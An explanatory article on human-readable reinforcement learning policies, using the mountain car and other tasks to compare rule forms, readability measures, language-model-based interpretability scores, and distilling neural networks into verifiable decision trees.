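# Compact, Human-Readable Policies and Situation-Action Rules in Reinforcement Learning

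## What is a policy written as situation-action rules?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The result is a policy, a rule or function the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Today the policy is usually a neural network, stored as thousands or millions of numbers. A policy written as situation-action rules instead consists of lines of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action", which a person can read, dispute and edit. The demand for such policies comes mostly from fields where mistakes have serious consequences. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) names autonomous driving and medicine, where people need to inspect a learned policy before deploying it.

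### The mountain car

The mountain car, a toy problem from Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis, illustrates the basic terms. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so it has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum.

Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the version in a standard library of test tasks, describes the situation by two features, the car's position (from −1.2 to 0.6) and its velocity (from −0.07 to 0.07). Together they form the state. The agent has three actions: push left, do nothing, push right. At every step the simulator updates the velocity,

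new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × push − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position),

where push is −1, 0 or +1, and then adds the new velocity to the position. The slope term can be two and a half times as large as the engine term, which is why full throttle fails on the steep part. The reward is −1 for every step. An episode ends when the car reaches position 0.5, or after 200 steps.

The return is the total reward over an episode, so a car that arrives after 120 steps has a return of −120 and one that never arrives has −200. Many set-ups also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) uses a version of the task where the car can push with any force up to a limit, and sets γ to 0.985, which gives the 200th reward about a twentieth of the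 weight of the first. The mountain-car returns quoted below are undiscounted.

The one-sentence rule "push in the direction you are moving" is enough to solve the task. Such a push always adds energy, so each swing carries the car higher. When Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, ran this velocity rule, the car reached the flag in all 1,024 episodes, with a mean return of −119.5 over the first 100. The rule is good but not optimal. Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023), in *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed a nearly optimal policy that averaged −96 on almost the same task, which lacked the "do nothing" action.

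The rule also doesn't cover a car at rest, which has no direction of travel, and every episode starts with the car at rest. Kundu found that pushing left first takes about 11 more steps on average than pushing right first. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. Under the velocity rule, the Q-value of "push left" at the start is therefore about 11 lower on average than that of "push right". An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could act perfectly by always taking the action with the highest Q-value.

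A linear policy for the same car scores each action by adding a weight times the position, a weight times the velocity, and a constant. The agent takes the action with the highest score. With three actions, the policy has nine numbers. *A General Markov Decision Process Framework for Directly Learning Optimal Control Policies* (2019) reports a linear controller that solves the task. The velocity rule is also a linear policy, with a score of −velocity for left, zero for nothing and +velocity for right, so seven of its nine numbers are zero. Training seldom produces weights this simple, but a patient reader can still plot where one score overtakes another, because the boundaries are straight lines on a chart of position against velocity.

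The network that Kundu trained for this car has two inputs, two layers of 64 units and three outputs, for a total of 192 + 4,160 + 195 = 4,547 numbers. Each unit uses its own weights to compute a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then squashes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. Nearly all the weights contribute to every decision, so no weight corresponds to a single situation, and the practical way to learn what the network does in a state is to run it. Policies that aren't neural networks can be just as opaque. The black-box mountain-car controller in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) is a table of 151,941 numbers.

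Language models have begun to make some progress with such weights. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a smaller mountain-car network and asked which task it came from. It was right in 4 of 10 attempts, and elsewhere its answers mostly followed the number of inputs and outputs. It did better at repairing a network that never reached the flag. Given that network's 4,547 weights, the simulator's source code and one recorded episode, it correctly diagnosed that the car always pushes right, and all five of its edits worked. It wrote the velocity rule into a single hidden unit whose signal overrode those of the trained units. The repaired network is therefore practically the same policy as the one-sentence rule, though only the rule is legible.

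### Five ways to write the rule down

The velocity rule can be written in any of the usual forms, which differ in what happens when two rules conflict or when no rule applies.

| Form | The velocity rule in this form | If two rules disagree | If no rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered rule set | "Moving right: push right." "Moving left: push left." | A vote, or the rule with the best record wins | A gap, unless the system supplies a default or a new rule |
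| Ordered decision list | "If velocity > 0, push right; otherwise push left." | The first match wins | The last line is a default |
| Decision tree | "Is velocity above 0? Yes: push right. No: push left." | Cannot happen | Cannot happen |
| Program | `return RIGHT if velocity > 0 else LEFT` | The order of execution decides | Whatever the code returns, or an error |
| Plain sentences | "Push the way you are moving." | The reader judges | The reader judges |

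Unordered rule sets need the most extra steps to choose an action, because several rules may match a state, or none may. Caillière and Museux, in *État de l’art de l’apprentissage par renforcement de politiques déclaratives*, describe how learning classifier systems, an old family of rule learners, handle both cases. The system collects every rule that matches the current state, groups the rules by action, estimates each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest estimate. If no rule matches, it creates one that does.

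Bishop and colleagues use fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. A car creeping to the right might count as 0.6 "moving right" and 0.4 "moving left". Each rule votes for one action, with a weight equal to the truth of its condition, and the score of action a is

g(a) = (summed truth of the rules that vote for a) / (summed truth of all rules).

The policy chooses the action with the highest score. If no rule is true to any degree, the formula divides zero by zero, so the rules together have to cover the whole state space. Voting gives smooth behaviour but makes the policy somewhat harder to read, because several rules contribute to a decision.

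In a decision list the responsibility is undivided, but a line means little outside its place. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, evolve such lists and print this one for the mountain car:

1. If velocity > 0, push right.
2. Otherwise, if position is between 0.30 and 0.60 and velocity > −0.07, push left.
3. Otherwise, if position > 0.30, push right.
4. Otherwise, if position < 0.60, push left.
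5. Otherwise, if velocity > −0.03, push right.
6. Otherwise, push left.

Lines 2 and 3 look contradictory, and only their order determines which one applies. Most of the list has no effect. The episode ends at position 0.5, so line 4 covers every case that the first three lines leave, and the last two lines never apply. Line 3 would need a car high on the right slope to be already rolling back at top speed, which cannot happen because there is not enough hill above it to pick up that speed. Line 2 gives the same action as line 4. The list therefore reduces to "if velocity > 0, push right; otherwise push left", which is the velocity rule with a left push at rest.

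That reading of the rule, which would not have been possible from a network's weights, also casts doubt on the score. Shahnazari and colleagues report a mean return of −88.7 from a single run, better than the near-optimal −96 of Bishop and colleagues, but Kundu's figures suggest that this rule should average about −130. The most likely explanation is lucky starting positions, since the evolutionary search scores each candidate on only five episodes and keeps the best.

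Readers also need to check what a policy's default action does. Shahnazari and colleagues describe the default as typically a conservative or safe choice, usually action 0, but in the mountain car task, action 0 is a full push to the left.

A decision tree avoids both conflicts and gaps because each question splits the remaining states in two, so every state ends at exactly one leaf. The path to that leaf is a rule that a reader can understand without the others. However, a condition that matters in several branches has to be repeated in each. A program can do everything a tree can, and it can also keep variables, such as a count of the swings so far, so that its action depends on more than the current state. Sentences are the most compact form, but they leave the most unspecified. For example, "Push the way you are moving" doesn't cover a motionless car, so whoever follows it has to decide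 what to do in that case.

### Readable policies and readable descriptions

Rules in any of these forms can either control the car themselves or describe what a network does when it controls the car. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) divides the literature this way, counting 54 works that learn a policy readable by its form and 34 that build a surrogate model, a readable imitation of an opaque policy. Glanois and colleagues use "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and "explainability" for an operation performed on it afterwards.

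The way rules were produced does not determine whether they are the policy or a description of it. Caillière and Museux distinguish a middle group of methods that first train a black box and then derive a readable policy from it. If engineers install the derived tree and discard the network, the tree is the policy, and its faults are also faults in the car's behaviour. If the network still controls the car, the tree is a description, and it may have faults that the car's behaviour lacks, or lack faults that the behaviour has.

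A rule can agree with a network in most states and still perform much worse. Kundu also had Claude write mountain-car networks from scratch, and the best of them averaged −103.7. The velocity rule, which pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, matched that network's action in 95% of the states the network visited. The network brakes in the other 5%, and this accounts for its entire advantage of about 16 steps over the rule.

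Rules can also be partial, whereas a complete policy gives an action for every state. "If the car is rolling left, push left" is sound for about half of the drive but doesn't cover the rest, so it cannot drive the car unless something else chooses the action in the other states. Partial rules can still record a criticism, or override a network in a few situations where people know better. Rules that only forbid an action are nearly always partial, because ruling out one of three pushes leaves two to choose from.

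At the opposite extreme, a rule set can easily be complete if it is allowed to be long. Caillière and Museux point out that the table of Q-values in the classic Q-learning algorithm already amounts to a rule set, with one rule per state. Bishop and colleagues derived their near-optimal policy from a grid of 1,000 positions by 1,000 velocities, so writing it out would take a million lines, though each line would be clear.

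### From production systems to networks and back

Situation-action rules are older than modern reinforcement learning. In the 1960s and 1970s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon modelled human problem solving with production systems, which consist of a store of condition-action rules and an interpreter that repeatedly finds the rules that match and fires one. People wrote those rules by hand, but John Holland, at the University of Michigan, wanted them to evolve. In 1978 Holland and Judith Reitman published the first learning classifier system, in "Cognitive Systems Based on Adaptive Algorithms". Conditions in such systems were typically strings like #1###0, where # means "don't care", and a genetic algorithm bred new rules from the successful ones. In 1980 Stephen Smith, at Pittsburgh, instead bred whole rule sets that competed with each other.

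"Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition", by John Grefenstette, Connie Ramsey and Alan Schultz (1990), describes SAMUEL, the system that comes closest to the present subject. SAMUEL was tested on a simulated aircraft that had to dodge a missile by choosing how sharply to turn. Each rule gave intervals for named readings, such as the missile's range and bearing, so a pilot could have read it. A genetic algorithm evolved complete rule sets. Each rule also had a strength, which rose or fell with the outcome of every episode in which the rule fired, and SAMUEL used these strengths to choose between conflicting rules.

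Two problems held this line of work back. First, Bishop and colleagues write that systems that evolve individual rules tend to build up large rule bases that are hard to interpret and hard to scale beyond mazes, so their main advantage, readability, shrank as the tasks grew. Second, readable rules need named features. Deep networks could learn from raw screen images, where a rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is bright" would not help a reader understand the policy. Performance rose with deep networks, but according to Caillière and Museux, the readability of the learned policies disappeared.

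The networks then contributed to the revival, because a small tree or program can be trained to imitate a well-trained network. Of the papers on such surrogate models that Saulières lists, only two are older than 2018, though the list draws on surveys published since 2020, which favours recent work. People also wanted to use learned policies in places that already run on written procedures. Caillière and Museux, who work at the aerospace company Thales, give the example of air traffic control, where every procedure rests on explicit, internationally standardised rules. A controller who receives a suggested change of heading has to be able to connect it to one of these rules.

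All this work aims to let a reader say "in this situation that action is wrong" and point to the line responsible. In the mountain car task, for example, pushing left from rest is usually a mistake. Line 4 of the list printed above causes it, because that line is the first to match a motionless car at the bottom of the valley. Changing "velocity > 0" in line 1 to "velocity ≥ 0" fixes it. Four of the five networks that Claude repaired for Kundu have the same flaw in the constants of the output layer, and Claude had called the left push "a good opening". The flaw showed up in one episode out of 1,024, when the car backed into the left wall and ran out of time.

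## What makes a policy readable, and how is that measured?

The mountain-car rules are easy to criticise because they are short and because the reader already knows what "position" and "velocity" mean. Shortness helps little without that knowledge. "If x₁₇ > 0.3, take action 2" is as short as the velocity rule, but a reader can't tell whether it is a mistake. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses "decomposability" to mean that every part of a model, including each input, has an intuitive explanation. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered features are not decomposable.

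### Where the words come from

In control tasks, engineers usually name the features by hand. Named features can still add up to something that has no name. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, extract rules from trained networks, and one of their rules for a simulated swimming robot with two motorised joints applies when

0.2 × (angle of joint 1) + 0.7 × (angle of joint 2) + 0.2 × (tip's speed along x) − 0.6 × (tip's speed along y) + 0.2 × (turning speed of joint 1) > 0.4.

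Lopez-Miguel and colleagues look at the two largest weights and interpret the sum as a folded posture, probably the stroke that produces thrust. They also built a tool with sliders that let a user set the robot's pose and see which rule applies. Interpreting weights this way is risky. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

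Video games start from pixels, so somebody has to produce the features first. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2023) converts Atari games into lists of objects, each with a category, position, size and colour. One method searches the picture for each object's known colours in the places where it can appear. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle and the scores are the same orange, so the method tells them apart by location. The other method reads the game's 128 bytes of memory. The team worked out what the bytes mean by correlating them with the positions of objects on the screen and by changing bytes to see what moved. Reading memory is about 50 times faster and keeps track of objects that blink or overlap, but both methods need manual work for every game.

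An object list gives coordinates, whereas people tend to think in relations such as "the key is to my right". A decision tree that compares one coordinate at a time with a fixed threshold can only approximate that relation, using many questions. Logical predicates state it directly. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, present NUDGE, a system that learns rules such as this one, for a game in which the agent has to fetch a key:

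right(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, key), ¬has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1).

In words, the rule is to go right if you don't have the key and the key is to your right. Some earlier logic-based learners invented predicates with no stated meaning, which made their policies hard to interpret. NUDGE uses only predicates that people supply, so it can learn only policies that those predicates can express.

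NUDGE's rules also have weights, so a reader can't tell what the policy does from the rules alone. In a game about opening chests, the learned policy had a mean return of 5.66, while the same rules with every weight set to 1 averaged 0.51, about the same as random play.

When nobody can write an extractor by hand, a network can learn the vocabulary. Concept-bottleneck agents, for example, learn from labelled examples to report concepts that people have named. Other systems look for objects without labels, which is difficult on Atari because many objects are only a few pixels wide. The OCAtari paper compares methods by F1 score, which combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that are reported. Two label-free systems averaged 31% and 77% over seven games, while the method that reads memory averaged 94%. The 94% somewhat overstates its accuracy, because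 it measures agreement with the colour-based method, which the same team also built by hand.

### When the words are wrong

A sound rule can produce a bad action if its facts are wrong. NUDGE stores each fact as a probability, for example 0.6 that object 2 is an enemy and 0.3 that it is close. If that enemy is actually adjacent, an agent with the rule "jump when an enemy is close" may still walk into it, because the probability of "close" is too low. Editing the rule would not help, because the error is in the detector. A person can compare a readable list of facts with the screen to tell a detection error from a bad rule.

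Such errors compound quickly. If a rule depends on three objects and the detector gets each one right in 94% of frames, independently of the others, it gets all three right in 83% of frames. At 77% per object, it gets all three right in 46% of frames.

Omissions are harder to notice than errors. OCAtari counts only small things that the agent can interact with as objects, so its object list for Ms. Pac-Man leaves out the maze, and no rule based on that list can refer to a wall. A reader who knows the game will picture the maze anyway, and may approve a rule that doesn't account for it.

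### Working out one action and reading the whole policy

Once the words have a meaning, the next issue is how many of them there are. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A linear policy for the mountain car, printed by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, shows what this involves. It scores the three actions as follows, where p is the position and v the velocity:

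- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

For a car at rest at p = −0.5, the scores are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the policy pushes the car right. Choosing this action takes six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons, whereas the velocity rule needs one comparison.

The linear policy uses all nine of its numbers for every action, so working out one action takes about as much effort as reading the whole policy. In a tree, working out one action can take much less effort than reading the whole policy, so Lipton distinguishes simulatability based on the computation for one decision from simulatability based on the model's total size. A full tree of depth 20 reaches any action in 20 comparisons, which a patient person can do in a minute or two, but it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, too many for anyone to read.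 The mountain-car network that Kundu trained has only 4,547 numbers but needs about 4,400 multiplications for each action. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

Even in trees of ordinary size, the full tree is much longer than the path to any one action. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues print part of a depth-7 tree for a pendulum task. Reaching any action takes at most seven comparisons, but the full listing is more than 200 lines long.

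How much of a decision tree someone needs to read depends on their job. An air traffic controller checking one suggested heading needs only the path that led to it. An inspector checking that the policy never turns towards other traffic may need every branch. Researchers usually cap the tree's depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does to keep its trees simulatable. The cap directly limits how many tests a reader must follow for one action, but it limits the size of the whole tree only loosely, because each extra level can double the number of leaves.

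Kohler and colleagues measure both kinds of readability without human readers. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a stand-in for the effort of working out one action, and the policy's size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it. They first "unfold" each policy into plain Python that runs one operation after another, because a call to a software library hides the operations it performs. Before unfolding, policies of the same type took nearly the same time however many parameters they had. After unfolding, trees were faster than networks, but a network could be smaller in bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

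Earlier comparisons had not accounted for these details. Some counted all of a tree's nodes, although most nodes play no part in any one decision, and others compared running times across different software. Unfolding also has limits. If a program contains a loop whose length depends on the state, its unfolded size changes from one step to the next. Processor time is also a questionable measure of human effort, because multiplying two long decimals is much harder for a person than comparing them but takes a processor only slightly longer.

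### Counting leaves, questions and bits

Three simple counts describe a decision tree. The number of leaves is the number of separate rules. The depth is the number of questions on the longest path. The average path length is the number of questions that the agent answers in a typical state:

average path length = Σ (share of visited states that end at the leaf) × (number of questions on the way to it),

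where the sum runs over all leaves. If one question settles 80% of the visited states and the rest need five questions, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, although the depth is 5.

Rules that contain formulas need a broader count. The ORCAID measure adds up the non-zero weights in the conditions, the number of conditions in the rules, and the non-zero numbers in the action formulas. A two-rule policy for the mountain car with adjustable force scores 5 + 6 + 5 = 16.

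All these forms can be compared by description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the policy to someone who already knows the possible features, thresholds and actions. One example is a full tree of depth 3, which has 7 questions and 8 leaves, in a problem with 4 features, 16 possible thresholds for each feature, and 4 actions.

- Each question names a feature (log₂ 4 = 2 bits) and a threshold (log₂ 16 = 4 bits), so the 7 questions take 42 bits.
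- Each leaf names an action (log₂ 4 = 2 bits), so the 8 leaves take 16 bits.
- The tree's shape takes one bit for each of its 15 nodes, to say whether the node is a question or a leaf.

The total is 42 + 16 + 15 = 73 bits, less than the space that ten letters take up in a text file. The same code gives the other examples the following sizes, with the network stored at 32 bits per number:

| Policy | Work for one action | Size of the whole | Description length |
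|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity rule, as a tree | 1 comparison | 2 leaves | 13 bits |
| Full tree of depth 3 | 3 comparisons | 8 leaves | 73 bits |
| Full tree of depth 20 | 20 comparisons | 1,048,576 leaves | about 10.5 million bits |
| Kundu's network | about 4,400 multiplications | 4,547 numbers | about 145,500 bits |

The bit count depends on what the receiver already knows, so moving a policy's complexity into its features lowers the count. Given a feature called "pushing left is best here", any two-action policy reduces to one question and 13 bits, but this count excludes the work of computing the feature. Similarly, the bit count of a rule about whether an enemy is "close" leaves out the program that finds the enemy. Description lengths are therefore comparable only between policies that use the same vocabulary.

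### Two meanings of "compressed"

Cognitive scientists also speak of policy compression, but they mean something different. Their measure is the mutual information between states and actions, which is how much an observer learns about the state by seeing the action, or equivalently how strongly the action depends on the state:

I(S; A) = Σ p(s) π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / p(a)].

Here p(s) is how often the agent is in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that it then takes action a, p(a) is how often it takes action a overall, and the sum runs over all states and actions. The idea is that reacting to the state uses limited mental capacity, so people save effort by using the same response in many situations. An agent that always does the same thing has a mutual information of zero.

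A policy can be short to describe and still have high mutual information between states and actions. For example, suppose a panel has four coloured buttons and a light that shows each of the four colours equally often. The policy "press the button that matches the light" is one short sentence, but the mutual information between the light's colour and the button pressed is 2 bits, the maximum for four actions.

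An example of the opposite case is a mountain car policy defined over a million state cells, all of which the car visits equally often. The policy pushes left in 10,000 cells scattered without any pattern and right in all the others. Its mutual information is only 0.08 bits because the action is nearly always the same, but writing the policy down takes about 80,000 bits because the exceptions have to be listed. Penalising mutual information therefore produces policies whose actions depend less on the state, and these are not necessarily easier to read.

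### Return minus a price, or return under a limit

Once a researcher has chosen a complexity measure C, there are two ways to include it in the objective. With J for a policy's expected return, the penalised form is

maximise J(π) − λ · C(π),

where λ is the price of one unit of complexity, measured in return. The constrained form is

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ k,

where k is the size limit. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write a general formula for interpretable models that contains a penalty and a constraint together, and they leave the choice of both to the field of application. For tables of named features, a small number of terms is usually part of what makes a model interpretable. For photographs it usually isn't, since a classifier that looked at only a few pixels would be no easier to understand.

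The penalty per line, λ, is hard to choose well. In the mountain car, the million-line table of Bishop and colleagues takes about 23.5 fewer steps than the two-line velocity rule, so it scores better on the penalised objective only if λ is below about 0.00002 steps per line. Few people would know whether to set λ above or below that value. A length limit, such as one page, is much easier to state and to check.

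The trade-off curve shows the best return available at each size limit. It never falls as the limit rises, because a larger limit still permits every smaller policy. Setting a size limit and penalising each leaf don't always select the same points on the curve. Suppose the best trees with 2, 4 and 8 leaves have returns of 100, 110 and 180. With a penalty, the four-leaf tree scores higher than the two-leaf tree only if the penalty is less than 5 per leaf, and higher than the eight-leaf tree only if it is more than 17.5. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so the penalised form never selects the four-leaf tree, even though it is the best choice under a limit of four leaves.

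Published curves show the best policies that a search found, so the true curve may be higher. The curves also depend on the measure. Kohler and colleagues plot the return of the best of about 40,000 policies against both time per action and size in bytes, because the two measures can rank the same policies differently.

### Language models as readers

The measures so far count symbols or operations, but language models can also be used to test whether a policy makes sense to a reader, without paying human readers. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) proposed a score called LINT. One copy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, explains a program in everyday language without going through it line by line. Another copy checks the explanation for programming jargon. A third is given only the explanation and a description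 of the programming language, and makes five attempts to rebuild the program. The score, from 0 to 1, is how closely the best attempt behaves like the original.

On ten simple programming tasks, every ordinary program scored 1, and every deliberately unreadable version, a winner of a contest for obscure code, scored 0. Bashir and colleagues then tested 20 machine-written policies for a small strategy game. Policies rebuilt from explanations of the originals chose the same action as the originals in about 94% of states. Adding 10 lines of useless code to each original lowered agreement to 87%, and adding 23 lines lowered it to 73%. A different policy picked at random from the 20 also agreed with the original in 73% of states, so by this measure an explanation of the heavily padded program was no better than a guess.

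These results show that LINT detects clutter, but not that it tracks human understanding, because no people took part. Bashir and colleagues note that a model may have far more knowledge of strategy games than the beginners meant to learn from the policy. They also advise against training a system to maximise the score, since the explanations could then turn into a code that only the models can interpret. The score also depends on which model reads the policy. If the reader were as strong as the Claude model that repaired Kundu's networks, a policy that no person could follow might get a high LINT score.

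Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead had six language models compare the ORCAID rules with a decision tree and rate both from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, such as whether the rules match the physics of the task and how easily someone could trace a failure. For the mountain car, the ORCAID rules averaged 4.3 and the tree 2.1, and in seven of the nine tasks all six models preferred the ORCAID rules. But several questions are about whether there are too many regions or parameters, so the ratings partly repeat the size count. The models also never had to predict an action, so the ratings don't test simulatability.

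One reason to check these verdicts with people is that the ORCAID rules rely on weighted sums, and the user studies cited by Kohler and colleagues found decision trees easier to understand than equation-based models. A 200-line tree may well be an exception, but only tests with human readers can settle that, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave the comparison with human judgement to future work. The proxies used by Kohler and colleagues have only slightly better support. Time per action ranks trees ahead of networks, as the user studies do, but this agreement on broad types of model is weak evidence that the measure can predict which of two trees a person would understand better.

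The best evidence that a formula can predict human understanding comes from outside reinforcement learning. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, put eight multiple-choice questions about mathematical formulas to each of 334 people. Some questions asked for a formula's output or its graph, and others how it behaves as one variable changes. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a simple equation to the result:

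readability (%) = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × direct nestings of such operations.

Size here is the total number of variables, constants and operations in a formula. Adding "+ x" to a formula lowers its predicted readability by 0.9 points. Wrapping the formula in a sine adds fewer symbols but lowers predicted readability by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the sine is applied directly to a cosine. A formula's contents therefore matter much more than its length, so length alone can be a misleading measure of a policy's readability.

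The equation accounted for about 55% of the variation in data held back from the fitting. This links it to human performance, but the evidence comes from only 73 groups of similar questions, and many respondents came from universities or an online mathematics forum. Virgolin and colleagues then used the equation to guide a search for new formulas. They call the resulting formulas "arguably" more interpretable, but did not test them with a second group of readers.

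## Can a trained neural network be condensed into a small decision tree?

Distillation starts from a network that already performs a task well, called the teacher, and trains a simple policy, called the student, to copy it. This turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning. Each example pairs a state with the teacher's action in that state, and standard software can fit a decision tree to thousands of these pairs in seconds. A tree with a handful of leaves can match the network on easy tasks, but on harder ones the tree tends to be too large to read, to perform poorly, or both.

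### Copying, and why errors compound

In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the teacher plays some episodes while the computer records every state and action. A tree-fitting program, usually CART, then finds the question about the state that best separates the recorded actions, splits the data by the answer, and repeats the search on each part. A common measure of how mixed a group of examples is, the Gini impurity, is 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of action k. A group with 90% "left" and 10% "right" has an impurity of 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, and a group with only one action has 0. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) notes that finding the smallest possible tree is NP-complete. No known method does this quickly in every case, so CART chooses one question at a time.

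A cloned student has examples only from states that the teacher visits. One wrong action can take it to a state the teacher never visits, where it is likely to err again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies this effect for a student that errs in a share ε of the teacher's states, in episodes of T steps where a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. A first error can happen at any step and spoil all the steps after it, so the expected loss can grow with T²ε instead of Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the worst-case loss is 10, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

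Ross and colleagues saw the effect in a racing game, where a simple student learned to steer from a person's demonstrations. More demonstration laps did not reduce the number of falls off the track, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned student often got stuck right against obstacles because it had no examples from that position.

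Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples where the student goes:

1. The teacher plays, and the program fits a first student to the recorded pairs.
2. The student plays. For every state it visits, the program records the action that the teacher would have taken there.
3. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new student to the whole collection.
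4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for some rounds, the program keeps the student that does best in a test.

With one lap per round, the racing student stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The worst-case loss also falls from T²ε to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the student itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the teacher takes over afterwards. u is small if the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one mistake loses the game, in which case the guarantee is no better than before.

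DAgger needs a teacher that can label any state on demand, which is tedious for a person but easy for a network. Kohler and colleagues compared distilled policies and found that behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on both classic control tasks and simulated robots.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike, although some barely matter and others end the episode. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives each state s the weight

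w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Here V(s) is the return that the teacher would collect from s onwards, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action.

In the cart-pole task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, earning 1 point per step until the pole falls. The Q-values below are invented to illustrate the effect of the weight.

| State | Q(push left) | Q(push right) | V | Weight |
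|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole upright, cart in the middle | 150 | 149 | 150 | 1 |
| Pole about to fall to the right | 1 | 150 | 150 | 149 |

Suppose the data contain 990 states of the first kind and 10 of the second. A tree with the single leaf "push left" matches the teacher's action in 99% of these states but soon drops the pole. VIPER resamples the training set so that each state appears in proportion to its weight. The dangerous states then make up 1,490 / 2,480 = 60% of the examples instead of 1%, so CART can't reach high accuracy without fitting them.

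The weight can overstate the loss from a mistake. If three actions are worth 100, 99 and 0, the state gets a weight of 100 even if the tree only confuses the best two, which loses 1 point. The exact loss is V(s) minus the Q-value of the tree's action, and over an episode these losses add up to the return the tree gives up. But VIPER needs one weight per state to resample the data before the tree exists, so it uses the worst case.

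Bastani and colleagues also constructed a corridor in which the student with higher fidelity earns less. The best prize lies behind a turn near the left end, and a slightly smaller prize lies at the right end. A student that always goes left matches the teacher everywhere except at the turn, but it collects nothing. One that always goes right collects nearly the full prize, even though it contradicts the teacher almost everywhere. The best way to judge a tree is therefore to let it act. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) tests a tree of depth 7 this way, mainly by checking whether it keeps its balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive episodes.

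VIPER calculates its weights from Q-values, which many teachers do not provide. For a teacher that outputs action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability instead. For teachers with continuous actions, such as a force of any size, Kohler and colleagues had to use unweighted copying.

### What small trees made provable

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check, whether or not a person could read them. In Atari Pong, described by seven features such as the ball's position and velocity, their network won every point, scoring 21. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to match that score, and plain DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. Cart-pole took only three nodes (one question and two leaves). Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, took 9,757 nodes, and that tree earned a return of 4,014, compared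 with the network's 4,189.

The most complete proof concerned a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. A 31-node tree played this game perfectly in tests. Each leaf of the tree gives one fixed action, and under a fixed action the ball and paddle move by linear formulas that change only at a bounce. The whole game can therefore be written as a finite set of linear inequalities. Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a program that determines whether such a set has a solution, to search for a starting state from which the ball would not return safely within 40 steps.

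Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in this situation, so copying it into a tree had introduced the flaw. The researchers traced the miss to a region where the tree's action was clearly bad and added one question at the top of the tree to correct it. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also fixed the problem. Each check took under five seconds.

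The other proofs were narrower. The cart-pole proof covers ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. A robustness check on Atari Pong measured how far a state can shift before the action changes. The check took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network, the Reluplex tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

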